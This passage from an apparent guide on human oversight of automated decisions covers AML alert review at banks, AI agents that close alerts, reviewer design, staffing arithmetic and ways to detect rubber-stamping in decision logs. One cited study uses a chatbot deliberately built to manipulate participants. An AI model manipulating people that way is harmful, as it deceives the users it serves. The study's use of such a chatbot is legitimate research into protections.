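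### Re-examining closed alerts

Banks commonly call the staff who handle alerts the first line and the compliance staff who check their work the second line. The second line can reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts. US banks must also arrange independent testing of their anti-money-laundering (AML) programmes. In June 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, ordered a Texas-based bank to improve this testing, according to Orrick's *Texas bank consents to OCC BSA/AML order* (2026).

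A small sample can easily miss a serious problem. Suppose the invented bank's analysts report 70 of the day's 90 real alerts and close the other 20 along with the 999 false ones. About 2% of the closures are then wrong. If the second line re-examines 50 closed alerts at random, it has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no mistakes, although the analysts have missed over a fifth of the real cases. With a sample of 150, the chance falls to about 4%.

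The second reviewer also needs to check the transactions themselves. If the first analyst wrote "consistent with customer's business" and the second reads only that note, the check confirms that the file contains a reason, but not that the reason is true. The bank can test this more directly by planting errors, because it already knows the right answer.

### Testing just below the threshold

Re-examining closed alerts can't find suspicious activity that never reached an analyst. For that, a bank has to investigate a sample of items that scored too low for review and count how many would have led to a report. The cut-off is probably reasonable if hardly any would, but if many would, the bank should lower it or change how the system scores them.

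Bank of America ran such tests, got alarming results and left the cut-off unchanged for years. Its system, Event Processor, combined alerts into groups and scored each group. Investigators saw only groups that reached 20 points. Alerts in groups that stayed below 20 "retired" after 13 months without anyone investigating them. Merrill Lynch, a brokerage in the same company, relied on this system and is the subject of the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) from the SEC, the US securities regulator.

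The companies regularly sampled groups below the 20-point cut-off, and some types were more likely to justify a report than groups above it. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a summary of FinCEN's findings, puts the share that justified a report at 38% to 45% just below the cut-off. By comparison, only 8% of the alerts that the invented bank's analysts review are real. Some high-risk factors added just one point to a score, which helps to explain why so much suspicious activity stayed below 20.

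The bank lowered the cut-off in December 2023. When it went back through the groups it had ignored, it found nearly 8,900 missed reports covering almost $4 billion of activity that no analyst had seen.

Staffing appears to have influenced the cut-off, as it did for the recruiter who ran out of time at number 200. The bank expected the lower threshold to double the number of investigations and require about 750 more people. A 2021 adjustment to the scoring had been presented as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of reports. Because banks can't investigate everything, someone needs to decide in advance how many lost reports are acceptable and what evidence would change that decision. Legal 500 reports that the bank had no objective limit on missed cases for most of the period.

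Whoever commissions a test also shouldn't be able to dismiss an unwelcome result. In 2023 the bank's global head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps. The conclusion of the second version was that the system was "working as intended". A bank should keep both results, record what changed between the tests and have someone outside the team decide which to believe.

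### AI that drafts or closes alerts

Banks have begun to automate investigations as well as alerts. In *Supporting AI adoption in AML/CFT* (2026), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority describes AI as already embedded in anti-money-laundering work and warns that fixed monitoring rules are under growing strain. Current systems differ greatly in which tasks they leave to people.

The AI agent sold by FIS, a banking technology company, gathers evidence and recommends what to do, but an analyst must confirm before any case closes. Amalgamated Bank, which helped to design it, projects that initial reviews will take over 90% less time and deeper investigations about 98% less. The Paypers cites research that analysts spend 40% to 60% of an investigation assembling data. If so, automating all of that work would cut a 20-minute review to between 8 and 12 minutes. Cutting it by over 90%, to less than 2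 minutes, would also require the analyst to spend much less time thinking about the evidence. Some of that reduction may be harmless, if a clear summary makes the answer obvious, but a bank that achieves it should check that its analysts haven't begun accepting recommendations as a matter of routine.

Starling Bank in the UK has gone further, with an agent that investigates an alert, writes the record and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026). Starling has not disclosed how much of the agent's work people review. It may check a large sample afterwards or have staff approve reports before they leave the bank. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank around €34 million in 2024 for weak financial crime controls, including having no formal method for testing its sanctions screening.

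Automation can also turn one analyst's decision into many. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) describes a rule at Bank of America that automatically released payments if they matched an alert an analyst had previously cleared. An analyst who cleared one transfer to a supplier might have cleared the next 50 without knowing it. If criminals later took over the supplier's account, the record would still link those payments to a human decision, but the analyst would have considered only the first transfer. An expiry date on each clearance would limit the damage.

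Regulators have so far mostly applied existing duties to these tools. According to the consultancy Kroll, the FCA has avoided AI-specific rules and expects a person to "own" the outcome. In the United States, FinCEN's order requires Bank of America to keep its monitoring technology under appropriate oversight and to hire a consultant to assess whether it works. A person can own the outcome without reviewing every alert. A bank could let AI close simple alerts and have investigators re-examine enough of them to measure the AI's mistakes, which might catch more laundering than asking exhausted staff to approve everything. The bank would have to describe those closures as automated. Decisions that affect the customer directly, such as freezing an account, must also comply with data protection law.

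### Who answers for a missed report

Amalgamated Bank's chief information and operations officer says that investigators remain accountable for final determinations. That is reasonable if an investigator closed an alert despite having the evidence and enough time. But it can't apply to groups that scored 19 points or to alerts waiting in a queue. The OCC found that Bank of America had 200,000 alerts with no assigned investigator in 2024, according to Crowley and Priamursky.

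US law puts the reporting duty on the bank. The bank must also designate one or more people to coordinate and monitor daily compliance. This role is often called the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) officer, after the main US law on money laundering. The UK equivalent is the money laundering reporting officer, who falls under the Senior Managers regime. Kroll notes that the FCA can hold a designated senior manager personally accountable if an algorithm fails. These officers are responsible for whether the bank's alert review system works, though they don't review each alert themselves.

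The recent US penalties were against companies. FinCEN can fine individuals, but its $1.2 billion order names only Bank of America, which admitted the violations. Bank of America's brokerage, Merrill, paid a separate $7.5 million without admitting the findings. Merrill had used its parent's software and sampling, but the SEC found that it had "retained all responsibility" for filing its own reports. A company that relies on someone else's monitoring therefore needs to see the test results and be able to insist on changes.

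Naming an officer achieves little if the business side can overrule them. In 2022 Bank of America's compliance staff recommended closing the accounts of an online car auction company after more than 100 AML cases. The team managing the relationship objected that the company was "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. Risks persisted even after staff raised them with the BSA officer and the head of the business line. The investigators who reported the problem didn't have the authority to end the relationship.

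## Designing a review that can change the outcome

Bank of America's investigators had the facts but not the authority. A reviewer can also have full authority to reject a suggestion but no facts to judge it by. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a reviewer must have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to be effective.

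### Four conditions and how to check them

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How a manager can check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that changes the result | Have a reviewer reject a test case, then follow it until the letter, payment or account status changes |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the case and the software to recognise a wrong suggestion | Take ten decisions the organisation later reversed and see whether the reviewer's screen showed the decisive fact |
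| Self-control | The freedom and attention to choose an action and carry it out | Time a careful colleague on ten cases and compare that with the time reviewers get; look at shift lengths and breaks |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to prevent the harm that the review exists to prevent | Read the reviewers' targets, and ask what happened to the last person who often disagreed |

The check on causal power can reveal that a reviewer's decision has no effect. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes the same fault in software development, where a reviewer's rejection is recorded but the rejected action can still proceed. In a benefits office, a caseworker might click "reject" after the day's payment file has already gone to the bank.

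A reviewer can have the wrong intentions for the role without any malice. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who has to watch for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if correcting unfairness means inviting people the software ranked lower. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions, but satisfying work may make good intentions more likely.

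Sterz and colleagues reached their conditions by argument, without testing them on reviewers, and do not specify how much knowledge or time is enough. But the conditions help a manager find which part of a review is broken, and many descriptions of oversight are too vague even for that. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and found that researchers invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

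### Choosing which items a person reviews

Reviewers can spend longer on each item if they check fewer, but somebody has to choose which ones. Many organisations review the items closest to the cut-off, where the software's predictions are least certain. This misses errors in predictions made with high confidence. For example, software that fails to recognise a foreign degree may score the applicant 5 out of 100, far below the scores selected for review.

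It is usually better to choose which suggestions to review based on the consequences of a mistake. In hiring, the applicants the software marks "reject" need more review because nobody will meet them, whereas interviewers will meet everyone marked "progress" and can catch mistakes then. In screening for money laundering, the transfers the software lets through need more review because nobody complains about them. In both cases, the organisation should also review a sample of the other group.

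The evidence for these rules is mostly reasoning and cases such as Bank of America's cut-off. Experiments on review usually give every participant a fixed set of items, so they don't test how to choose which items to review.

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

Sterz and colleagues say that a score anchors how people read a case, and suggest withholding the software's output until the reviewer has made up their own mind.

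The best-known supporting experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested three kinds of *cognitive forcing*, steps that make people think before they accept advice. People had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or request it. Among 199 participants, cognitive forcing reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with simply adding explanations. It helped most among people who already enjoyed effortful thinking, who may be the reviewers who need it least. Participants disliked the extra steps, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*.

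Cognitive forcing also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions, and their overall results did not differ significantly from those of people working without AI (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). In a more recent experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing did not protect people from biased AI advice about mental health emergencies.

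Reviewers who decide first may also dismiss the software when it could have corrected them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists were more likely to accept an AI's triage recommendation if it matched their own judgement. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports, in a summary of earlier research, that people often discount advice that is far from their first estimate. However, clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed at first.

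An organisation can limit this problem by having a second person look at every case on which the reviewer and the software disagree. That person should see the evidence before learning which answer came from the reviewer and which from the software. Having reviewers decide before they see the software's suggestion is then worth the extra work for refusals, account closures and other serious outcomes, where an independent opinion matters most, but it makes less sense for a queue of 10,000 minor alerts.

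### Showing a score, a category or just an order

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested whether people make better choices when they see more detail than a single overall score. They asked 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, to act as HR professionals and fill two posts, each time picking five of ten applicants within ten minutes. Half saw one overall matching percentage for each applicant, while the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

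The dashboard's ranking for each post contained three deliberate errors. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening an applicant's details.

People who saw the single percentage spent less time on the overview page than the others (106 seconds compared with 181, for the first post). But they opened as many details and chose as many suitable applicants. The paper's abstract recommends less aggregated data to improve decisions, but its results don't support that. Participants in both groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so neither display could have improved their choices much.

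The wording of a suggestion may matter more than its level of detail. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Biased AI recommendations made both groups call the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the same biased system only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending an action, participants' decisions stayed unbiased.

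This is a reason for the software to show "possible undeclared income" rather than "refuse". But a flag that people can easily disregard will also do less good when the software is right. The participants were also making hypothetical decisions.

A list in ranked order still conveys the system's suggestion after the scores and labels are removed. The hypothetical employer could shuffle the 200 applications its recruiter has time to read, so that the recruiter can't tell which ranked 3rd and which ranked 190th. Shuffling has little downside if the recruiter reads all 200, but it doesn't work for a caseworker who needs to see the most urgent messages first.

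### Which evidence and how much uncertainty to show

Explanations are the most popular remedy for blind acceptance, but they have often failed to help. They did not measurably improve the decisions of the merchant's fraud analysts. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In a trial reported by Healthcare Dive, a systematically biased AI model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding image-based explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

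One possible reason is that most explanations describe the model but don't help the reviewer check the case. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats checking as an effort that people weigh against its benefits. On that view, an explanation helps if it makes a wrong suggestion easier to catch. "Income: +12 points" doesn't do this, but "The claim gives monthly income as £900 and the tax record gives £1,400", with links to both documents, lets a caseworker look into the discrepancy in a minute or two. They might find that the tax record belongs to someone else with the same name.

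A system can be equally specific about its uncertainty. Sterz and colleagues note that adding confidence scores to a system's output has had inconsistent benefits. A 78% confidence score gives a recruiter nothing specific to check, and the software can be wrong even when its score is high. A note that it "found no degree in this CV" would have pointed participants in Kupfer and colleagues' study to the missing Magister.

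### Making acceptance and rejection equally easy

The Home Office's IPIC tool requires an explanation only when an official rejects its recommendation. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must report an override may avoid overriding when they think they couldn't justify it. The obvious remedy is to require the same short record for acceptances and rejections, and to remove any preselected answer or "accept all" button.

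Requiring reviewers to write a reason may not make them think harder. In *AI Watchdog*, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. Without protection, they followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. A warning at the relevant moment cut this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, *AI Watchdog* found no detectable benefit over having no protection. Each group had only 30 people, and the study tested a manipulative chatbot rather than a risk score, but the result is a reason to keep the form short.

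A record of the review is useful if the decision is later challenged. The reviewer should name the fact that decided the case, such as "payslip of 3 May confirms £900", because another person can check that but can't check "reviewed and agreed". Writing 150 of these records a day, at 30 seconds each, takes a team 75 minutes.

### Time per item: a staffing example

In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, participants who spent longer on applicants' details and opened more of them chose more suitable people. This is a correlation, and everyone had the same time limit, so more careful people may have both checked more and chosen better. Direct tests of how workload affects review are scarce. In Psychiatric Times (2026), a doctor describes a nurse who dismissed a risk dashboard without looking at it because she had four deteriorating patients and another refusing medication. This is one anecdote,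 but redesigning the dashboard would not have given her more time.

A manager doesn't need an experiment to find out whether a review is possible. Suppose an agency's software marks 400 benefit claims a day "pay" or "refuse". Five reviewers with 6 usable hours each have 1,800 minutes, or 4.5 minutes per claim. The manager times some careful readings and finds that they take 12 minutes each. The team can therefore review only 150 claims a day properly, and can't cover all 400 without reading less carefully.

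| Option | Claims a person reads properly each day | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More staff | 400 | 14 reviewers, nine more than now | Cost, and time to train them |
| Fewer claims | 250 | Renewing awards every two years instead of every year, plus four more reviewers | Errors in existing awards last longer |
| Automate 300 simple claims, with a right of appeal | 100, plus 30 appeals | The current team | Many people wrongly refused won't appeal |
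| Automate payments only | All 120 refusals, plus 30 random payments | The current team | Nobody appeals against an overpayment |

The second row assumes that 300 of the 400 claims are annual renewals, so renewing every two years removes 150 a day. The third assumes that 10% of the 300 people appeal and that each appeal takes 20 minutes, because the reviewer has to consider the claimant's arguments as well as the file. Appeals then use 600 minutes and leave 1,200 for the 100 harder claims. If 20% appealed, only 50 of the harder claims would get a proper reading.

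Automating payments is probably the best way for this agency to use its five reviewers. The software marks 280 claims "pay" and 120 "refuse", so reviewers can read every suggested refusal and still check 30 suggested payments chosen at random. Including those payments also stops reviewers from assuming that every file is a suspected refusal, provided the screen doesn't show which ones the software marked "refuse". The agency would have to follow the rules on automated decisions for claims the software decides alone.

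Changes that improve each review also take time. If reviewers decide before seeing the suggestion, and spend another 5 minutes on the one claim in five where they disagree with the software, the average rises from 12 minutes to 13. The team can then read 138 claims a day instead of 150. That still covers the 120 refusals, but leaves time for only 18 payments.

Software could shorten each review by gathering the documents so that reviewers don't have to search for them. If that cut a review to 8 minutes, the same team could review 225 claims. Reviewers should still read the originals, because those who read only the software's summary lose the independent source that helped Allegheny's screeners.

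### Freedom to disagree or to be unsure

Polish job centre clerks could change any profile, but some feared trouble with their supervisors if they did. An organisation can reduce that fear by having supervisors examine acceptances as often as overrides, and by setting no target for either. With a target of 10% overrides, for example, reviewers would reject some suggestions just to meet it.

Telling reviewers that they are responsible seems to do little to improve their decisions. Kupfer and colleagues told one group that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that the decision was theirs and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. These participants said they felt more responsible, but checked no more and chose no better than the control group. The researchers cite earlier studies in which people performed better when they were responsible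 for how they decided, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. Asking reviewers which documents they opened may therefore work better than telling them the result is their responsibility. The researchers also note that participants in any experiment expect someone to judge them, so the control group may have felt responsible anyway.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), putting money at stake made people more likely to override AI advice and improved their accuracy. Few organisations can copy this, because they would have to know which decisions were right.

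The same research suggests an easier change, which is to add an "unsure" option that sends the case to a colleague. In one of its studies without money at stake, people declined to answer about 35% of the time when they had no AI advice, and about 1% of the time when they had it. With money at stake and AI advice, the figure rose only to 7%. A reviewer who can only accept or reject has to decide even when in doubt, so the screen should offer the third option. The colleague also needs time for these cases. If reviewers are unsure about 10 of 150 claims and each takes 20 minutes, they will fill more than 3 hours of the colleague's day.

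Adding a second reviewer to every case is less promising, because two people who read the same score can make the same mistake. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation study by Skitka and colleagues in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

### Training on the software's known errors

Kupfer and colleagues warned one group of participants that similar systems make errors and that checking all the relevant information was essential. For the first post, these participants opened about 15 pages of detailed information on average, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second, the clear difference was in how long they spent reading applicants' chatbot conversations. They were more satisfied with their choices but did not select more suitable applicants. An organisation that judged this training by surveying participants' satisfaction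 would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports better results with a simpler task. In the first experiment, 175 students sorted images of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all of the same kind. Students told that 20% of its advice was wrong made fewer errors on those 10 samples than students told nothing about its accuracy, though the difference was significant only in the second half of the assisted task. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors is better than emphasising accuracy, but the group told "20% wrong" did not do significantly better than a group told "80% correct".

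In the third experiment, people who received a warning with the AI's advice still made more errors than people without AI. A warning can reduce the damage from a biased tool, but the tool may still not be worth using.

Practice with real errors may work better than a general warning. Kupfer and colleagues cite process control experiments in which people who had experienced the system's failures in training relied on it less afterwards. This is an improvement only if they would otherwise have relied on it too much, and Vicente and Matute note that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use AI. Training sets should therefore mix wrong and right suggestions in roughly the proportions reviewers will meet, and reviewers should be told the answer after each case. The agency can use decisions it has reversed on appeal as training material.

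Reviewers also need to be reminded of a tool's known errors when they review a case those errors could affect. In *AI Watchdog*, people who were briefed in advance flagged more of the manipulation, but followed the manipulative advice about as often as people with no protection. If a tool often misreads foreign qualifications, a note on each application that lists one is likely to be more useful than a warning in an earlier training course.

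### When reviewers should have less discretion

All these measures make it easier to disagree with the software, and that can make decisions worse, as it did for the bankers in the European experiment. Kupfer and colleagues note that standardised and mechanical selection methods have clearly outperformed HR professionals' intuition.

The more accurate the software is, the harder it is for overrides to improve on it. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of all wrong suggestions and mistakenly overturns 5% of right ones. With a tool that is right 80 times in 100, she fixes 10 errors and adds 4, so the number of correct decisions rises to 86. With a tool that is right 95 times in 100, she fixes 2.5 errors on average and adds 4.75, so the number falls to about 93. If *a* is the tool's accuracy, her overrides improve on it only if her rate of overriding wrong suggestions is more than *a*/(1 − *a*)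 times her rate of overriding right ones, which is 4 times for the first tool and 19 times for the second.

This calculation treats all errors as equal. If a wrongful refusal leaves a family without food and a wrongful payment costs the agency £60, a reviewer who prevents some wrongful refusals may be worth having even if total accuracy falls. The agency could let caseworkers change a refusal to a payment on their own but require a supervisor's agreement for the reverse. VioGén similarly lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it.

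Reviewers should have less discretion where the organisation has compared them with the software on the same cases and found that they do worse, and where they have no relevant information that the software lacks. The organisation should also have checked that the software isn't accurate at some group's expense, as the generic system in the European experiment was. Reviewers with less discretion can still correct facts. The rule might let them override the software only if a document contradicts the data it used, or if those data omit something relevant.

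Another method limits the answers a reviewer can choose, rather than the grounds for choosing them. Sterz and colleagues describe *conformal prediction*, in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system applies it automatically. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. A claims system might offer "pay" or "ask for documents" and rule out "refuse". But even with a 95% guarantee, the set could omit the right answer for about 20 of the agency's 400 claims each day, so reviewers need a way to pass those claims to someone with wider powers.

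Narrower discretion also weakens the claim that a person makes the decision. The ICO expects a reviewer to have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and a caseworker who may only correct dates and amounts probably lacks them. An organisation with good evidence for restricting its reviewers should treat the decisions as automated, and offer the explanation and right of appeal that come with automated decisions.

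## Detecting routine acceptance in decision records

A well-designed review can still turn into *routine acceptance*, where reviewers approve suggestions without making an assessment that could have changed the result. Employers in the ICO's recruitment study couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers relying too heavily on scores when many people applied. To show this, an organisation needs records of individual decisions, and it has to start keeping them before anyone asks for evidence.

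### What to log

| What to log | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The suggestion as displayed, with the software version and the cut-off | Whether a change in decisions followed a software update |
| When the suggestion appeared, and any decision the reviewer recorded before it | Whether the reviewer reached the same view independently |
| Which documents the reviewer opened | Whether they could have noticed a particular error |
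| Time spent on the item, and the length of the queue that day | Whether reviewers had time to check, and whether they used it |
| The decision, who made it and when it took effect | Whether the review came early enough to matter |
| The reason, including the fact that settled the case | Whether that fact is true |
| The later outcome, such as an appeal or a disputed payment | Whether the decision was right |

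The log also needs a row for every item that nobody opened. If the hypothetical employer's log adds a row only when the recruiter opens an application, it will have 200 rows and omit the other 800 applicants.

A log that meets the legal minimum may not be this detailed. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for checking systems against the EU's AI Act, checks for a system ID, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's ID, any risk flags and a link to the software version. It also rejects logs that cover only a sample of decisions. But an organisation could fill in all these fields without recording whether the reviewer opened the file. The framework's six-month minimum retention period comes from Article 19 of the Act. An employer that judges its hires after a one-year probation would need to keep the log for longer.

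### Why the agreement rate misleads

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no suggestions and 100 of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides those 100 and agrees with the other 900. A reviewer who overrides 10% at random also agrees with about 900, but catches only about 10 errors and overturns about 90 correct suggestions. The result is about 180 wrong decisions, compared with 100 from the software alone.

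| Reviewer | Agreement rate | Wrong suggestions corrected | Correct suggestions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful but fallible | 90% | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Overrides at random | 90% | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The gap can be even wider with less accurate software. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case where the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their decisions could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100% accurate. The range is widest when the agreement rate equals the AI's accuracy, so a manager who finds that the two match learns very little about how accurate the decisions are.

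The agreement rate limits how many errors a review can have corrected. If reviewers agree with 99% of 1,000 suggestions, 100 of which are wrong, they have corrected at most 10 of the errors. If Spanish officers keep 95% of VioGén's risk levels, they can have corrected no more than 5% of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. That is fair over a long enough period, but if 1% of suggestions are wrong, a reviewer who has handled 50 has about a 60% chance of not having met an error yet. After 500 suggestions, the chance is below 1%.

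A high agreement rate doesn't show that the software influenced anyone, either. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges followed recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for pretrial release decisions, 70% of the time. Yet *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which giving judges this tool had little overall effect on their decisions. Judges may often agree with a recommendation because they would have made the same decision anyway.

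### Three better measures

An organisation that knows which suggestions were wrong can calculate:

- **correction rate** = wrong suggestions corrected ÷ all wrong suggestions reviewed
- **overturning rate** = correct suggestions overturned ÷ all correct suggestions reviewed
- **net change in errors** = correct suggestions overturned − wrong suggestions corrected

The careful reviewer in the table has a correction rate of 60%, an overturning rate of 4.4% (40 of 900) and a net change of −20, meaning 20 fewer errors than the software alone. The random reviewer has rates of 10% and 10% and a net change of +80. When the two rates are equal, the reviewer's overrides are unrelated to whether the suggestion was right. Calculating all three measures separately for suggested refusals and suggested approvals can reveal many wrongful refusals that a good overall figure would hide.

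In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they rejected about 28% of the correct advice (the overturning rate) and about 39% of the wrong advice (the correction rate). They could partly tell good advice from bad, but because correct advice was three times as common, their overrides raised the share of wrong decisions from 25% to about 36%.

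A manager who tracks only accuracy can also mistake greater acceptance of advice for an improvement in spotting errors. Participants who saw only the overall advice were right 61.8% of the time. A second group, which also saw separate assessments of the car's photos and specifications, with written explanations, was right 66.9% of the time. Mishra and colleagues found that the second group did better because it followed more of the advice. It accepted 77.4% of correct advice, compared with 67.8% in the first group. It corrected only 35.4% of wrong advice, compared with 43.8%, though this difference could be due to chance.

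### When the truth arrives late or only for some people

Many organisations learn only months later which decisions were wrong. They should compare decisions that are equally old, or at least old enough for most complaints to have arrived. Otherwise last month's reviewers will look better than last year's only because fewer customers have had time to complain.

Some outcomes can't be observed, such as how a rejected applicant would have performed. Appeals provide some of the missing evidence. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of its draft guidance, advises organisations to monitor the reviews people request after an automated decision, because frequent reversals may reveal a fault in the system. But people who appeal aren't typical of everyone refused, so the share of appeals that succeed is not the error rate for all refusals.

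Where the evidence is on file, experienced staff can recheck a sample of cases, as banks do with closed alerts, but without seeing the software's suggestion or the first decision. They should start with the overrides, because accepting a suggestion doesn't change the number of errors. If they find that a reviewer was right in 60 of 100 overrides and wrong in 40, the reviewer's decisions contain 20 fewer errors than the software's suggestions.

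The correction rate is harder to estimate because it also depends on the errors the reviewer accepted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Suppose the experts check 90 of the careful reviewer's 900 agreements and find 4 wrong. That suggests about 40 wrong acceptances in total and a correction rate of 60%. With a sample this small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the estimate can distinguish a working review from a useless one but is too imprecise to rank two colleagues.

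Experts can't settle every case from the file. For example, they can't tell from it whether a person held in jail would have skipped court if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) faced this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases. The researchers counted a release as a mistake if the defendant then missed court or was arrested again, but they couldn't know whether the detained defendants would have done either. Assuming the best and then the worst about everyone detained, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

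The researchers narrowed this range by comparing judges on similar shifts, who received similar defendants but differed widely in how many they released. When a judge released nearly everyone with a low risk score, the outcomes showed roughly how often all such defendants would miss court or be arrested. Few judges were that lenient, so the researchers extended the trend across judges to the point where everyone would be released. They repeated this for a range of risk scores, then estimated how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's release rate. Comparing the algorithm and the judge at the same rate prevents a lenient judge from looking inaccurate just for releasing more people.

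Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, but they overrode it about as often as the other judges and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so neither their override rates nor the risk scores would have identified them.

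The method needs a great deal of data. Even with about 600 cases per judge, most estimates were too imprecise to show how an individual judge had performed. It also needs a single agreed measure of a good decision. The law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, whereas a recruiter may properly care about several things that aren't in any database.

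### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

An organisation can look for routine acceptance before it knows which decisions were wrong. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO has advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. Several patterns in the log can help an organisation judge whether reviewers made a genuine assessment, though all of them can have innocent causes.

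**Very short decision times can be a sign of routine acceptance.** At the benefits agency in the staffing example, a careful reading took 12 minutes. A reviewer there who accepts most suggestions within 40 seconds probably isn't reading the files. The manager should look at the median time, because one file left open over lunch can raise the average enough to hide dozens of hasty decisions.

Reviewers can properly decide some cases quickly, such as a claim with no signature. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes and judges usually decided beforehand from a short report, yet a few of those judges still outperformed the algorithm. Rechecking a batch of the fastest decisions would show whether speed is causing mistakes. A minimum review time would not help much, because reviewers could leave the file open and do something else.

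Deciding a case without opening the files is hard to excuse, because reviewers can't check evidence they haven't seen. They may have seen it elsewhere, though, perhaps on a summary screen or in a paper copy. The recorded reason may help. If it cites a figure that appears only in a bank statement the log shows as unopened, either the log is incomplete or the reviewer took the figure from the software's explanation.

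**Overrides in one direction only.** A caseworker who changes "refuse" to "pay" but never the reverse may be avoiding arguments with claimants. The software might also make most of its mistakes in that direction, or the rules might allow only one kind of override, as VioGén's do. Reviewers can also have a principled reason. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that judges in Virginia gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high risk scores. Youth may raise the risk of reoffending, but many people think it makes an offender less blameworthy. A manager should ask reviewers for their reasons before treating such a pattern as bias or laziness.

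An analyst who has closed 300 alerts with the words "consistent with customer's business" probably pasted the text. That may be harmless, since many alerts do have the same explanation and retyping it would waste time. An auditor can check 20 of the 300 against the transactions. If some of the customers have no business, the analyst closed their alerts without checking whether the reason applied.

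If an agency's reviewers agree with 88% of suggestions on quiet days and 97% on busy ones, they may be skipping checks to keep up, or the busy days may bring a batch of annual renewals, which the software nearly always gets right. To find out which, the agency can compare agreement on quiet and busy days for the same type of claim. It can also look at days when the queue grew only because a colleague was ill, since an absence doesn't make the claims simpler.

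Agreement can also rise for reasons other than workload. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed during the pre-election period. A manager who sees agreement rise after a newspaper story or a disciplinary case should consider whether reviewers are protecting themselves.

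### Comparing reviewers who receive similar cases

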